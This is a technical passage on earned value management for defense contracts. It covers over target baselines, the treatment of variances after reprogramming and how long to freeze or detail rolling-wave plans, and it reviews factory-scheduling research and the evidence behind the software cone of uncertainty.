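The draft of EIA-748's Revision E that Ugljesa and colleagues presented lists the single point adjustment among the permitted reasons for changing figures already reported. The older guideline more vaguely allowed changes that improve the baseline's integrity. The draft makes the procedure's status clearer but doesn't specify who must approve it.

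### Over target baselines and schedules

Formal reprogramming produces an over target baseline, an over target schedule or both. An over target schedule could in principle require no extra budget, but a longer schedule usually costs more. The change may also be partial. If one subcontractor is responsible for most of the trouble, the two sides can replan only that part of the work.

The argument for planning openly for an overrun is that a plan nobody can meet is useless for controlling the project. GAO's *Overtarget Baselines and Schedules* warns that very large variances can hide newer problems that managers could still address. If every report shows a team far over budget, a further slip in one month is hard to notice, but a realistic baseline would make it visible.

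#### Notice in the standard, approval in the contract

Revision D of EIA-748 covered over target baselines in one sentence of Guideline 8, which required prior notice to the customer. Guideline 31 required contractors to prevent unauthorized revisions to the program budget but did not describe what an authorized overrun would involve. In the draft of Revision E, Ugljesa and colleagues give the subject its own guideline, Guideline 27, which requires the contractor to propose and document an over target budget or schedule and to notify the customer before implementing it. The explicit coverage of schedules is new, but the customer's role is still to receive notice.

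The requirement for approval comes from the defense contract. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War requires the contractor to ask the contracting officer for approval to begin. The request must include a top-level projection of cost or schedule growth, a decision on whether to keep the existing variances, and a timetable for setting the new baseline. The government generally acknowledges the request within 30 days, but acknowledgment is not approval. A company that adopted the standard voluntarily, without such a clause in its contract, would apparently only need to give notice.

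#### When a new baseline is worth the trouble

PARCA offers several rules of thumb to use together when deciding whether to reprogram. GAO gives a similar set with somewhat different limits. We can apply them all to the 95-unit contract by assuming that it is in month 24, with a baseline schedule of 50 months and a current forecast of 56.

| Test | PARCA | GAO | Example contract |
|---|---|---|---|
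| Projected cost growth on the remaining work | Above 15% | Above 15% | 25% |
| Projected growth in total schedule | Above 10% | No figure | 12% |
| Share of work complete | Above 20% | 20% to 85% | 40% |
| Time remaining | At least 18 months | At least a year | 32 months |

The contract meets every test. The cost test compares the forecast cost of the remaining work with its budget:

$$\text{Projected growth} = \left(\frac{EAC - ACWP}{BAC - BCWP} - 1\right) \times 100 = \left(\frac{71.25}{57} - 1\right) \times 100 = 25\%$$

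The 71.25 units came from dividing the budget for the remaining work by the cost performance index (CPI), so the budget cancels out:

$$\text{Projected growth} = \left(\frac{1}{CPI} - 1\right) \times 100$$

This exceeds 15 percent when the CPI is below 1/1.15, or about 0.87. With this kind of forecast, the test therefore checks only past efficiency. The result is the same whether 57 units of work remain or 5, which is one reason to combine it with the tests for time and completion.

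Managers who estimate each remaining work package separately may get a very different result. If they believe they can finish them all on budget, the forecast total is 104.5 and the projected growth is zero. The 9.5 units already lost don't count, because the test covers only future work. An optimistic forecast can therefore remove the justification for a new baseline.

PARCA's warning signs also include a large gap between the CPI and the to-complete performance index for the contractor's own forecast. To finish for 104.5, the team would need an efficiency of 1.0, after managing 0.8 so far. The forecast might still be right, but somebody should explain what will improve. Other signs on PARCA's list are work packages with no budget, heavy early use of reserve and a baseline with too much of its budget in the early work. On a rolling-wave project, these may be signs that managers have been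 paying for near-term work with budget from later packages.

The 18-month limit allows for setting up the new baseline, which PARCA says often takes up to six months, and then using it for at least 12 months. PARCA gives no comparable reasoning for the 15 percent, 10 percent or 20 percent limits, so a contract at 14 percent is not clearly better off than one at 16. More basically, PARCA asks whether better information for managers would be worth the time and money.

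### From the request to the new baseline

PARCA divides the process into twelve steps, some of which overlap. In steps 1 and 2, the contractor documents why the current plan no longer works, proposes ground rules, dates and a way to treat the old variances, and gets permission to proceed. The contractor initiates the process because the main purpose is to help the contractor manage the work.

Steps 3 to 5 establish what remains to be done and when. The two sides agree on the remaining scope, down to work packages and planning packages. The customer must authorize any additional work separately. The contractor then draws up a new master schedule and estimates the probability of finishing by the forecast date. The customer decides what probability is acceptable, normally between 50 and 80 percent. If a date the government wants is less likely than that, and the contractor can't find a workable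 alternative, PARCA recommends changing the date or the scope.

In steps 6 and 7, control account managers revise their detailed schedules and estimate the cost of all the remaining work. The contractor removes duplicated effort, and senior managers may challenge the estimates. These challenges are a reasonable check on padding, but they could also bring back the pressure that made the original budgets too low. The government's own review of the estimate provides some protection against that.

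Steps 8 to 10 turn the estimate into a baseline. Entering the data can take from a few days to several months, and it is not unusual for a contractor to need one accounting period to enter the figures and another to correct them. Managers check the result, the government must accept the estimate at completion, and the contractor sets the budget for the remaining work equal to its estimated cost. The contractor may follow its normal rolling-wave process here, so a new baseline with a believable total may still rest on rough estimates for distant work.

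In steps 11 and 12, the contractor makes final corrections, and senior managers on both sides commit to the plan. An integrated baseline review normally completes the process, and it can be shorter if the government was active in the earlier steps. The contractor may ask to report less while the work is going on, but it must still report at least its actual cost.

Under this sequence, the contracting officer first approves an attempt to replan on the basis of a top-level projection, and the government reviews the detailed figures later. GAO expects much more in the initial request, including a bottom-up estimate with an allowance for risk, a validated schedule, an explanation of what went wrong, and measures to stop it from happening again. GAO's version gives the customer a better basis for its decision, but the contractor must do much of the replanning before it knows whether the customer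 will allow a new baseline.

### What happens to the old variances

PARCA describes five ways to treat the variances that built up under the old baseline. The contractor can eliminate all of them, eliminate only the schedule variance, eliminate only the cost variance, reset selected parts of the work, or keep all the variances. It may never alter actual cost, which has to agree with the accounting records.

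The four choices that apply to the whole baseline give these results for the example contract. The last two columns are based on the total allocated budget, which is the new baseline plus management reserve. They apply if the contractor still has its 5 units of reserve and doesn't need more.

| Treatment | Planned value | Earned value | Actual cost | New baseline | Total budget | Excess over contract budget base of 100 |
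|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate all variances | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 118.75 | 123.75 | 23.75 |
| Eliminate schedule variance only | 38 | 38 | 47.5 | 109.25 | 114.25 | 14.25 |
| Eliminate cost variance only | 54.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 118.75 | 123.75 | 23.75 |
| Keep all variances | 45 | 38 | 47.5 | 109.25 | 114.25 | 14.25 |

In every row, the new baseline is earned value plus the 71.25 units that the remaining work should cost. When the contractor eliminates all variances, the arithmetic for the total is

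$$47.5 + 71.25 + 5 = 123.75.$$

The forecast cost of 118.75 is 18.75 units above the contract budget base. The other 5 units of the excess are reserve, which the contractor may not have to spend.

The table simplifies the last two treatments slightly. PARCA wants a contractor that keeps a schedule variance to budget the late work at its new estimated cost, which would change the planned value to date but not the total. PARCA's account of eliminating only the cost variance also contains a mistake. The text puts the total budget below the forecast by the amount of the schedule variance, but the formula and diagram make the two equal, as the table does.

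The best choice depends on what managers can still learn from the old figures. If a cost problem is likely to continue, keeping the cost variance preserves a useful trend. If the contractor has performed well but has far too little budget for the work ahead, there may be no significant variances to remove. If one subcontract is in trouble, resetting only that subcontract keeps good information about the rest of the program.

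The choice of treatment also affects the official overrun, which PARCA defines as the excess of the total budget over the contract budget base, to be used for incentives where relevant. On the example contract, the official overrun is 23.75 units under two of the treatments and 14.25 under the others, although the forecast cost is always 118.75. The other 9.5 units still appear as a cost variance, but a reader who looks only at the official overrun could miss them.

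### What the new baseline leaves unchanged

An over target baseline changes the plan that managers use to measure performance, but not the scope of the work, the price or the other terms of the contract. The contract budget base in the example remains 100. If the new schedule runs past the contract's delivery date, the old date and any penalties for missing it still apply. The customer may negotiate compensation for the delay. In PARCA's sample approval letter, the contracting officer excludes the additional budget from the calculation of the contractor's fee.

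A larger budget does not provide any money either. Who pays depends on the type of contract. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government may have to find more funds or reduce the scope. Under a fixed-price incentive contract, GAO notes that the contractor pays part of the cost above the target and all of the cost above a ceiling. If the ceiling on the example contract were 115 units and the final cost were 118.75, the contractor would pay the last 3.75 units and its share of the 15 units between target and ceiling.

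Approving a new baseline is separate from reporting under the Nunn-McCurdy law, which requires the Defense Department to notify Congress of large increases in the unit cost of major programs.

If the government refuses the request, it can suggest changes in scope and ask what they would save. It can also name a date or a maximum cost and ask the contractor what would have to change to meet it. PARCA's last suggestion is "factoring", which presumably means cutting the budgets of all the remaining tasks by the same proportion. The example contract has 57 units of budget for 71.25 units of expected work, or 80 percent, so a task that should cost 10 units would get a budget of 8. Managers could then treat a CPI of 0.8 as normal and look for tasks that did worse. The official baseline would stay within the contract, and the overrun would show up month by month.

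### Reading the figures afterwards, and doing it again

A single point adjustment makes cumulative performance look better than it is. Suppose the contractor eliminates all variances on the example contract and then spends 12.5 units to earn the next 10. The cumulative CPI is 57.5 divided by 60, or about 0.96. But the team's efficiency under the new plan is

$$CPI_{OTB} = \frac{57.5 - 47.5}{60 - 47.5} = \frac{10}{12.5} = 0.8,$$

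which is no better than before, even though the new budgets were supposed to be realistic. PARCA therefore tells analysts to calculate the indices from the date of the new baseline. The difference matters a great deal for the forecast. With 61.25 units of budgeted work left, the cumulative CPI gives a final cost of about 124 and the newer one about 137.

One bad month wouldn't justify the higher forecast. PARCA suggests that comparing the variances before and after the change may become informative after about six months. In the meantime, spending from the new management reserve is a useful signal, since a contractor with realistic budgets shouldn't need much of it soon.

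When a contractor reprograms every year or makes frequent single point adjustments, PARCA sees evidence of poor discipline, an unwillingness to make realistic estimates and "attempts to hide true performance from decision makers". Ideally, a contract should go through formal reprogramming at most once, although a very long one may need it again. PARCA also cautions that a new baseline does not by itself prevent further cost growth.

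GAO gives the Airborne Laser, a missile-defense program, as an example of repeated changes. Between 1996 and 2003 the program went through several restructurings and new baselines, and the cost of its main development contract rose from about $1 billion to about $2 billion. GAO then projected that, even after these changes, the contract would exceed the contractor's latest estimate by $431 million to $943 million. The program's technology was unusually difficult, so the case doesn't show that the new baselines caused the overruns.

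## Guidance and mathematical models on how far ahead to plan in detail

Defense contractors have to keep their detailed plans ahead of the work, but no official rule sets how far ahead. In its interpretation guide, DoD (2019) asks contractors to consider the acquisition environment and how they run their programs when they set a freeze period. It gives no number of months for either the freeze or the detailed-planning window. Contractors mostly get their numbers from auditors, consultants and each other. Researchers in factory scheduling have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s and explain their answers better, but those answers apply to a different kind of work.

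### What practitioners advise

According to GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015), detailed tasks typically last 4 to 8 weeks and cover work within about six months to a year of the current date. GAO considers detailed work hard to forecast beyond 9 to 12 months, and notes that some schedules have only 2 or 3 months of detail. It advises program managers to set the length of the detailed planning period according to the project's size, phase, scope, risk and complexity.

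The window can end on different dates for different parts of the work. If part of the distant work is already well defined, GAO wants it in the schedule as soon as possible. A shipyard building the fifth ship of a class could plan the hull in detail years ahead and still leave a new radar in a planning package. But GAO warns against detailing poorly defined work so early that planners have to revise it constantly, because more detail doesn't necessarily make a schedule more accurate.

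Humphreys & Associates give a nine-month window as an example for production. For a volatile development program, they suggest planning about four months in detail and reviewing every month or two, so only two or three months of detailed plans remain just before a review.

The consultancy Ten Six treats six months as only a guideline, since some programs can comfortably plan eight or ten months ahead and others only four to six. Its typical minimum is a "look-ahead" that covers the current month and the next three. The manager has to break down any planning package that enters this period, or move the part that isn't ready to the date when the team expects to do it. If a planning package's start date passes before anyone has broken it down, the contractor can lose the use of the package's budget and has to ask the customer for permission to plan the work again.

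None of this advice is based on comparing programs with different planning windows. Six months became customary because reviewers kept seeing it, so the sources' rough agreement may partly come from copying. The agreement is also less impressive because the sources mean different things by "detail". Pasko (2006), in *Using planning packages to achieve earned-value goals*, draws on the procedures of the defense contractor BAE Systems and allows an ordinary work package to last up to six to nine months, with activities or milestones inside it. A contractor could fill a six-month window with one such package, where GAO would expect several tasks in sequence.

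### Planning to a date or to a milestone

GAO prefers windows that end at a milestone because windows of a fixed length may leave the plan with too little detail. Suppose a program has a design review at the end of month 8. An initial six-month window would leave out the detail for the last two months before the review, so the team would have to extend the window to the review to check from the plan whether it will be ready.

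A milestone is also a sensible place to stop detailed planning, since a review may change the design and therefore the later tasks. Ten Six gives the same option, with work packages up to a preliminary or critical design review and planning packages after it.

But a window that ends at a milestone shrinks as the milestone approaches, leaving the team almost no detailed plan in the last month, so the contractor also needs a minimum window. The freeze period can also force the team to settle the budgets and dates for months 9 and 10 before it knows the outcome of a review at the end of month 8. If the freeze covers the current month and the next, month 9 freezes when month 8 begins, and month 10 freezes when month 9 begins. Unless the review leads to a contract change, the team may spend two months working against a baseline that the review has made obsolete. GAO's advice on milestones doesn't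 deal with this conflict.

### How long contractors freeze the baseline

Most published figures for the freeze period are close to two months. Humphreys & Associates commonly see a freeze covering the current accounting period and the next one. Ten Six gives the same length as a minimum. Under the rules Pasko describes, a manager may normally replan only unopened work packages that start after the next accounting month.

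Humphreys & Associates add that the length usually varies with the work. Software teams tend to have a shorter freeze and window, while a company that builds many copies of a fighter jet knows more in advance and can freeze for longer. The firm's consultant, answering a reader's question, also argues that a longer freeze makes managers look further ahead. That is plausible, but it also makes them commit earlier, when they know less.

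Contractors and the government have found it hard to settle how far ahead to plan in detail. When the Defense Department circulated its interpretation guide, industry sent 363 comments, and PARCA (2015) listed the definition of the freeze period among the main points for discussion.

### When later information cannot change the first decision

The best-known theoretical result concerns a workshop that must decide when to make a product and how much to make each time. Large, infrequent production runs save on setup costs but increase storage costs. In *Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model*, Wagner and Whitin (1958) showed how to find the cheapest schedule when demand varies from one period to the next, and that the workshop can sometimes do this without knowing the demand in every period.

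Suppose a run costs $100 to set up and storing one part for a month costs $1. Demand is 50 parts in month 1, 40 in month 2, 30 in month 3 and 80 in month 4. The cheapest schedule never needs a new run while old stock remains, so each run covers a whole number of months. For the first four months, the best schedules with each possible date for the last run are:

| Month of last run | Production | Setup cost | Storage cost | Total |
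|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 in month 1 | $100 | $340 | $440 |
| 2 | 50 in month 1, 150 in month 2 | $200 | $190 | $390 |
| 3 | 90 in month 1, 110 in month 3 | $200 | $120 | $320 |
| 4 | 120 in month 1, 80 in month 4 | $200 | $100 | $300 |

The cheapest option starts a new run in month 4, even though that run so far serves only one month's demand. Later demand can only make that run more worthwhile. A part for month 6 would cost $5 to store if made in month 1 but $2 if made in month 4. So the workshop should make 120 parts in month 1, whatever happens from month 5 onward.

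Wagner (2004), in *Comments on "Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model"*, gives the general rule for a problem with 50 periods. If the best schedule for periods 1 to 5 places an order in period 5, then demand in periods 6 to 50 can't affect the best decisions for periods 1 to 4.

When this happens depends on the numbers. If demand in month 4 is 50 instead of 80, the best four-month schedule has its last run in month 3, and the workshop can't yet be sure about its first run. It should make 90 parts in month 1 if demand in month 5 is 5, 120 if it is 40, and 90 again if it is 100, so a planner who stopped at month 4 could easily choose the wrong size for the first run.

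Federgruen and Tzur, in *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* (1994), measured how much information a workshop typically needs. In their terms, the forecast horizon is the period the planner must know about, and the planning horizon is the initial period whose decisions are then settled. In the first version of the example, these are four months and three months. They generated 435 problems with varying demand and costs and calculated the shortest forecast horizon for each. It typically contained only two orders, including the first, in most groups of problems and three in the rest. A few problems required information about more than 50 periods.

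The forecast horizon was usually shorter when demand and costs varied more from period to period. An unusually large demand or a cheap setup makes one period an obvious time for a new order, which separates the decisions before it from those after it. The variation in these problems is known in advance, at least up to the forecast horizon, whereas managers of volatile projects don't know what will change, so the result does not show that such projects need shorter planning windows.

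Federgruen and Tzur distinguish between schedule changes that may occur because the planner has added a new period and those that may occur because the planner has better data about the periods already included. A forecast horizon protects the first decisions only against changes beyond it. Wagner points out that an approximate method may do better than the exact one when planners solve the model again each period with revised forecasts.

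For a project manager, the theorem is more useful as a test than as a source of numbers. Before planning month 14 in detail, the manager can ask whether anything the team might learn about that month would change what it does in the next few months. If not, the manager can leave the detailed planning until later.

### Experiments with frozen factory schedules

A factory's master production schedule sets how many finished products it will make and when, and planning software works backward from it to the parts and materials. Factories freeze this schedule because, in a multi-level process, a small change in one order can force changes in the orders for its parts. This instability is usually called "nervousness". *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* (Blackburn, Kropp and Millen, 1986) compares freezing with four other remedies, including extra stock and forecasts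 beyond the end of the plan.

Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987), in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, simulated factories that froze part of the schedule and replanned the rest. They varied the lengths of the schedule and its frozen part, and the method of freezing. Freezing up to half of the schedule, which would be six months of a 12-month schedule, had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs under a wide range of conditions.

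The simulations also gave better results when the factory froze a set number of upcoming orders, however long those orders lasted, rather than a set number of weeks. This resembles GAO's preference for milestones, since both approaches put the boundary at a natural break in the work. The similarity makes GAO's advice a little more plausible, but the simulations did not model planning toward a design review.

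Sridharan and his coauthors studied single-level schedules. Zhao and Lee (1996) extended the work to products with several levels of parts, still with known demand, and found instead that freezing more of the schedule reduced both cost and instability. This makes sense because the factory gains little from being able to change the schedule when the forecast is always right.

The advantage largely disappeared when demand was uncertain. Zhao and Lee had already simulated this case in *Freezing the master production schedule for material requirements planning systems* (1993), for a company that made two products for stock and lost the sale whenever it ran out. Freezing more of the schedule still reduced instability, but it often raised costs and left more customers unserved. When the company froze by period, freezing the whole schedule gave the greatest stability but the worst service, and freezing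 a quarter gave the best service.

They also compared schedules of four and eight natural ordering cycles, a cycle being the usual time between orders. With known demand, the longer schedule did better. With uncertain demand, when information about the distant periods was poor, the shorter schedule had lower costs, fewer changes and better service. This is perhaps the factory result most relevant to the detailed-planning window, because these factories plan the whole schedule at one level of detail.

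#### The cost of changing the plan

Freezing a schedule is worth more when changes are expensive. In *The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling*, Lin, Krajewski and colleagues (1994) calculated the best freeze for a single product from a cost model instead of running a simulation for each case. In an earlier check against simulations of 16 factories, the model's cost estimates were within 1 percent.

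In the model, a change costs less the further ahead the factory makes it. For the simpler of the two products, with a low cost of change, adding 15 units costs 30 if done three periods ahead and about 11 if done eight periods ahead. Beyond 12 periods a change costs nothing, because 12 periods is the product's cumulative lead time, the time needed to plan and buy the materials and make the product.

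The best frozen period was at least as long as the cumulative lead time when changes were expensive, and as short as possible when they were cheap. The size of the forecast errors hardly affected the best choice. In Lin and colleagues' model, poor forecasts raise both the cost of the extra stock that a freeze requires and the cost of the changes that it prevents, and these effects roughly cancel. Lin and colleagues expected this to surprise managers, who might want a shorter freeze when forecasts are poor. Zhao and Lee, however, found that forecast errors influenced some of the best settings, so the result may depend on the type of factory.

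The two studies also differ on how often to replan. Zhao and Lee found that replanning less often improved costs, stability and service, while Lin and colleagues found that frequent replanning can be worthwhile when the frozen period is long. Suppose a factory freezes 12 periods. If it replans every four periods, eight are already frozen each time, so it can make changes only from period 9 onward. If it replans every two periods, the changes start from period 11, where they cost less. A manager can therefore combine a long freeze with frequent reviews, as long as the reviews change only distant work.

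#### Later studies

Factories with limited capacity have less room to recover from a late change. Xie, Zhao and Lee, in *Freezing the master production schedule under single resource constraint and demand uncertainty* (2003), simulated several products that share one limited resource and found that how the schedule was frozen significantly affected costs and instability there too. *Enhancing Rolling Horizon Production Planning Through Stochastic Optimization* (2024) explains that long production chains are particularly exposed to late changes because they usually take more than one period to react. New information just before the due date therefore comes too late for a revised plan to help.

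In *Stochastic Multi-Objective Sales and Operations Planning with Plan Stability Objectives*, Abay, Kaihara and Kokuryo (2026) used data from an Ethiopian vehicle assembler that buys its parts mainly from China. They simulated plans for a light pickup truck in which the first one to seven months were frozen and the company could still change the next five. Profit didn't differ significantly between the frozen periods. Plan instability was 29.6 percent lower with seven frozen months than with one, but customers waited longer and more of them gave up. Abay and colleagues chose three months for their later experiments, from a reasonable range of two to five.

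Their result can't be attributed to the freeze alone, because each extra frozen month also made the whole plan a month longer. They also had to estimate how customers' patience depends on the length of the freeze. Still, the result supports the earlier finding that a moderate freeze can cost little, and it shows that an average such as profit may hide harm to customers.

### Why these results only partly apply to projects

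Most of this theory concerns work that repeats. The bibliography *Forecast, solution, and rolling horizons in operations management problems* classifies more than 200 papers, mainly on inventory, production planning, capacity expansion, machine replacement and warehousing. A factory that makes too few pickups in March can make more in April or keep spares in case demand rises. A team designing a new radar can't keep a stock of finished designs. It can hold spare time and money, but those don't replace a missing test result.

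The sources of uncertainty also differ. In the factory models, planners mostly wait for news about demand, which arrives whether or not the factory is working. On a development project, much of the important information comes from doing the work, so waiting alone doesn't provide it. For example, the team may not know which tests it needs until it has finished the design.

A frozen factory schedule fixes what the factory will make, but an earned-value freeze fixes only the baseline, so the team may still do the work differently and report a variance. Freezing for too long leaves a factory with unsold stock or lost customers. On a defense contract, it leads to variances that managers must explain even when everyone agrees that the old plan no longer makes sense. The finding that a factory can freeze half its schedule at little cost therefore doesn't justify freezing six months of a defense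 baseline.

Lin and colleagues' finding that the freeze depends on the cost of change probably applies to projects too. A manager should settle a task's date well ahead if moving it would mean canceling a test range booking or paying a supplier to reschedule, but gains little by committing early if two engineers would only have to swap tasks. This is an inference from similar causes, since their model doesn't cover projects.

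### An illustration: how often to plan the next wave

A simple formula can express the trade-off between frequent reviews and stale plans. It models detailed plans somewhat like a factory's stock, which costs money to prepare in batches and loses value in storage. The formula is only an illustration with invented numbers, and no study has tested it on real projects.

Suppose managers review the plan every $R$ months, and each review takes $c$ hours of meetings and preparation. At each review they detail the next $R$ months of unplanned work. They must detail work at least $L$ months before it starts, so the detailed-planning window varies between $L$ and $L+R$ months. Managers detail work an average of $L + R/2$ months before the team starts it.

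Detailing one month of work takes $k$ hours. Every month that the plan waits, a fraction $r$ of it goes stale and somebody has to do that part again. The cost per month, apart from the initial $k$ hours that the managers must spend in any case, is about

$$\text{Cost} = \frac{c}{R} + k r\left(L + \frac{R}{2}\right).$$

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The cost is lowest when the gain from reviewing slightly less often equals the loss from slightly older plans:

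$$\frac{c}{R^2} = \frac{k r}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{k r}}.$$

If a review costs 40 hours, a month of work takes 200 hours to detail and 5 percent of the detail goes stale each month, then

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 40}{200 \times 0.05}} = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.8 \text{ months.}$$

With a lead time of two months, the costs for several intervals are:

| Months between reviews | Hours per month on reviews | Hours per month on stale detail | Total |
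|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 35.0 | 48.3 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 80.0 | 83.3 |

Planning two months at a time takes only about two hours a month more than planning three months at a time, so a manager doesn't need precise values of $c$, $k$ and $r$. Large errors waste more time. Planning a year at a time would take 35 hours a month more than planning a quarter at a time.

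Because the formula takes a square root, detail would have to go stale four times as fast to halve the best interval. At 20 percent a month, the best interval would be about 1.4 months. Humphreys & Associates' quarterly reviews for production and reviews every month or two for development would fit the formula if development plans went stale roughly two to nine times as fast as production plans. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do. The formula also assumes that detail goes stale at a steady rate, but estimates may not lose reliability evenly as they reach further ahead.

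The lead time $L$ doesn't affect the best interval, but each extra month of lead time adds 10 hours a month to the total. With six months of lead time, as in the production example, the total for quarterly reviews would rise from 48.3 hours to 88.3. If only the time spent on reviews and stale plans mattered, the best lead time would be zero.

The formula leaves out the benefits of early detail. If a forging takes 14 months to arrive, the team needs its specification and delivery date long before the rest of the work enters a six-month window. A forgotten task on the critical path can delay the whole program, which may cost far more than 200 hours of planning. In both cases, planning those few tasks further ahead makes more sense than lengthening the window for everything.

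The formula also does not account for milestones, which can make a lot of detail outdated at once. In the earlier example, suppose the design review at the end of month 8 is likely to invalidate half of any detailed plan for later work. Because of the freeze, the team must plan months 9 and 10 before the review, but it can wait for the results before planning month 11 onward. With a six-month calendar window, the team would also have planned months 11 to 14 in detail, at 200 hours each, and the review would have made about 400 of those hours useless.

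## Records of past estimates: the cone of uncertainty and accuracy classes

Planners usually justify coarse plans for later work by arguing that early estimates are too uncertain to support detail. If nobody knows within a factor of two what a new radar will cost, a week-by-week plan for its final tests looks like false precision. For evidence, software managers tend to cite a diagram called the cone of uncertainty, while cost engineers who work on chemical plants tend to cite a table of estimate classes, which has a quite different basis.

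### Where the cone came from

The cone of uncertainty plots the error in a project's estimates against time, with two curves that start far apart and meet at the end of the project. Barry Boehm, the software engineer behind the COCOMO cost model, published the diagram in 1981 in his book *Software Engineering Economics*. His curves start at four times and one quarter of the true figure, so an early estimate for a project that eventually takes 12 months could be anywhere from 3 to 48 months.

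Steve McConnell, who runs the software consultancy Construx, made the diagram famous in a 1996 book. In McConnell's version, which appears in Construx's *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty* (2019), the range narrows as the team reaches particular milestones:

| Milestone | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial concept | 0.25x | 4x | 16 |
| Approved product definition | 0.5x | 2x | 4 |
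| Detailed requirements complete | 0.67x | 1.5x | 2.2 |
| User interface design complete | 0.8x | 1.25x | 1.6 |

A team typically reaches the last row about 30 percent of the way through the schedule. Construx's *The Cone of Uncertainty* says the vertical axis shows the error "that has been found in estimates created by skilled estimators", which makes the cone sound like a summary of data.

Laurent Bossavit, a former board member of the Agile Alliance, had assumed the same thing and used the cone to illustrate the perils of project planning. Then, while drawing it for a class of software engineers, he realized that he didn't know what it meant. When he eventually bought Boehm's book, he found a footnote in which Boehm described the ranges as "determined subjectively" and intended as 80 percent confidence limits. Bossavit's chapter *The Cone of Uncertainty*, published by Leanpub, traces how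 later writers came to present this opinion as a finding without adding any data. In 1990 Luiz Laranjeira wrote in a research journal that Boehm's result was empirically validated, and cited the section of the book that contains the footnote. He then fitted a mathematical curve to the result. McConnell's 1996 book cited Laranjeira's paper as research suggesting that estimates improve as a team refines the software's definition. Construx later listed the paper as a theoretical foundation for the "empirical observation" of the cone.

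Boehm had a large database of projects for COCOMO, so his judgment was presumably better than a guess. But a manager can't determine from one expert's subjective range whether the right factor for an early estimate is two, four or six.

In a note, *Rubric*, Bossavit also checked the validation studies listed in Wikipedia's article on the cone. The article credited Boehm and his colleagues at the University of Southern California with later validating the model on US Air Force and other projects, but gave no citation. The other study was a NASA handbook for software managers, which recommends multiplying and dividing a requirements-stage estimate by 1.75 to get its range. Bossavit objects that this range, about 0.57 to 1.75, is much narrower than a factor of four. That is a little unfair, since the range falls between the second and third rows of McConnell's table, roughly where a requirements-stage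 estimate belongs. His stronger objection is that the handbook assumes uncertainty starts high and falls steadily, so its figures can't test whether it does.

### The Landmark Graphics projects

The best-known test is Little (2006), *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*. Todd Little compared estimated and actual project durations at Landmark Graphics, the Houston software company where he worked, using 882 estimates from 121 completed projects. Managers reported every week and updated the estimate whenever the core team agreed on a new one.

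The errors followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the ratios of actual to estimated duration formed a bell curve. In such a distribution, a few projects take far longer than expected. More surprisingly, Little found that the range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout the project.

A reanalysis on a software engineering blog, The Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021), helps to explain how this could be true when total estimates obviously do get better. A manager who has already spent 80 weeks on a project can't sensibly estimate that the whole project will take 70. So if the project eventually takes 100 weeks, the lowest possible estimate at that point is 80, and the actual duration can't be more than 1.25 times the estimate. If $p$ is the fraction of the project's duration that has passed, then

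$$\frac{\text{Actual}}{\text{Estimate}} \le \frac{1}{p}.$$

The limit is 4 when a quarter of the time has passed, 2 at the halfway point and 1.11 at 90 percent. One side of the cone therefore has to narrow, even if the managers learn nothing about the work ahead.

This arithmetic doesn't account for all of McConnell's cone. At 30 percent of the schedule, the cone's upper edge is already down to 1.25, while the arithmetic limit is still 3.3. A set of good estimates could confirm or contradict the part of the cone that the arithmetic doesn't explain, but evidence that estimates are very accurate near the end of projects provides almost no support for the cone.

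The Landmark data have their own limits because they come from one company and leave out canceled projects, which may have had the worst estimates. They also record what managers officially reported. Managers who expect to finish late have reasons to delay reporting it, and those who expect to finish early may want to keep the spare time in case something goes wrong.

### Error in the total and error in the remaining work

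People who say that estimates improve over time may mean that the error in the estimate of the project's total shrinks, or that estimates of the remaining work become more accurate. The error in the total can shrink even if estimates of the remaining work do not improve.

Suppose a project will take 100 weeks, and its manager always thinks the remaining work will take half as long as it really will:

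| Weeks elapsed | True weeks remaining | Estimated weeks remaining | Estimated total | Actual ÷ estimated total | Actual ÷ estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 25 | 75 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 75 | 25 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 10 | 5 | 95 | 1.05 | 2.00 |

The estimated total gets closer to 100 every time, although the manager never gets any better at estimating. The improvement comes entirely from replacing guesses about the future with records of the past. If $m$ is the estimated remaining time divided by the true remaining time, then

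$$\frac{\text{Estimated total}}{\text{Actual total}} = p + (1-p)\,m,$$

which approaches 1 as the project finishes, whatever the value of $m$. A second manager who always doubled the remaining time would give totals of 200, 175, 150, 125 and 110 weeks. Plotted together, the two managers' estimates would make a respectable cone.

Little's constant range most likely describes the remaining time, because the limit of $1/p$ rules out a constant range for the total time late in a project. If so, the Landmark managers' estimates of the total time improved, but their estimates of the remaining time were proportionally about as unreliable near the end as at the beginning.

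The distinction between estimating the total and estimating what remains matters only for proportional errors. In *The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures* (2009), Laurenz Eveleens of VU University Amsterdam uses the example of a bicycle ride that takes 11.25 hours. At the start, the cyclist expects it to take 7 hours. After 3 hours, the cyclist expects another 11, for a total of 14, and after 7 hours another 4.5, for a total of 11.5. The cyclist knows exactly how much time has passed, so any error in the total is also the error in the remaining time. After 3 hours, the error is 2.75 hours, which is 24 percent of the whole ride but 33 percent of what remains. After 7 hours, it is 0.25 hours, or 2 percent of the ride and 6 percent of the remainder.

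A customer funding a program cares about the error in dollars, which does tend to fall as work is finished. Rolling-wave planning depends instead on the estimate for a given block of work improving as the block approaches. The Landmark data can't show this, because they consist of forecasts for whole projects. Defense contractors could check it from their own records by comparing a planning package's original budget with the estimate made when they detailed it and with the final cost. For the control account described earlier, the original budget for months 4 to 6 was 300 hours and the detailed estimate was 340.

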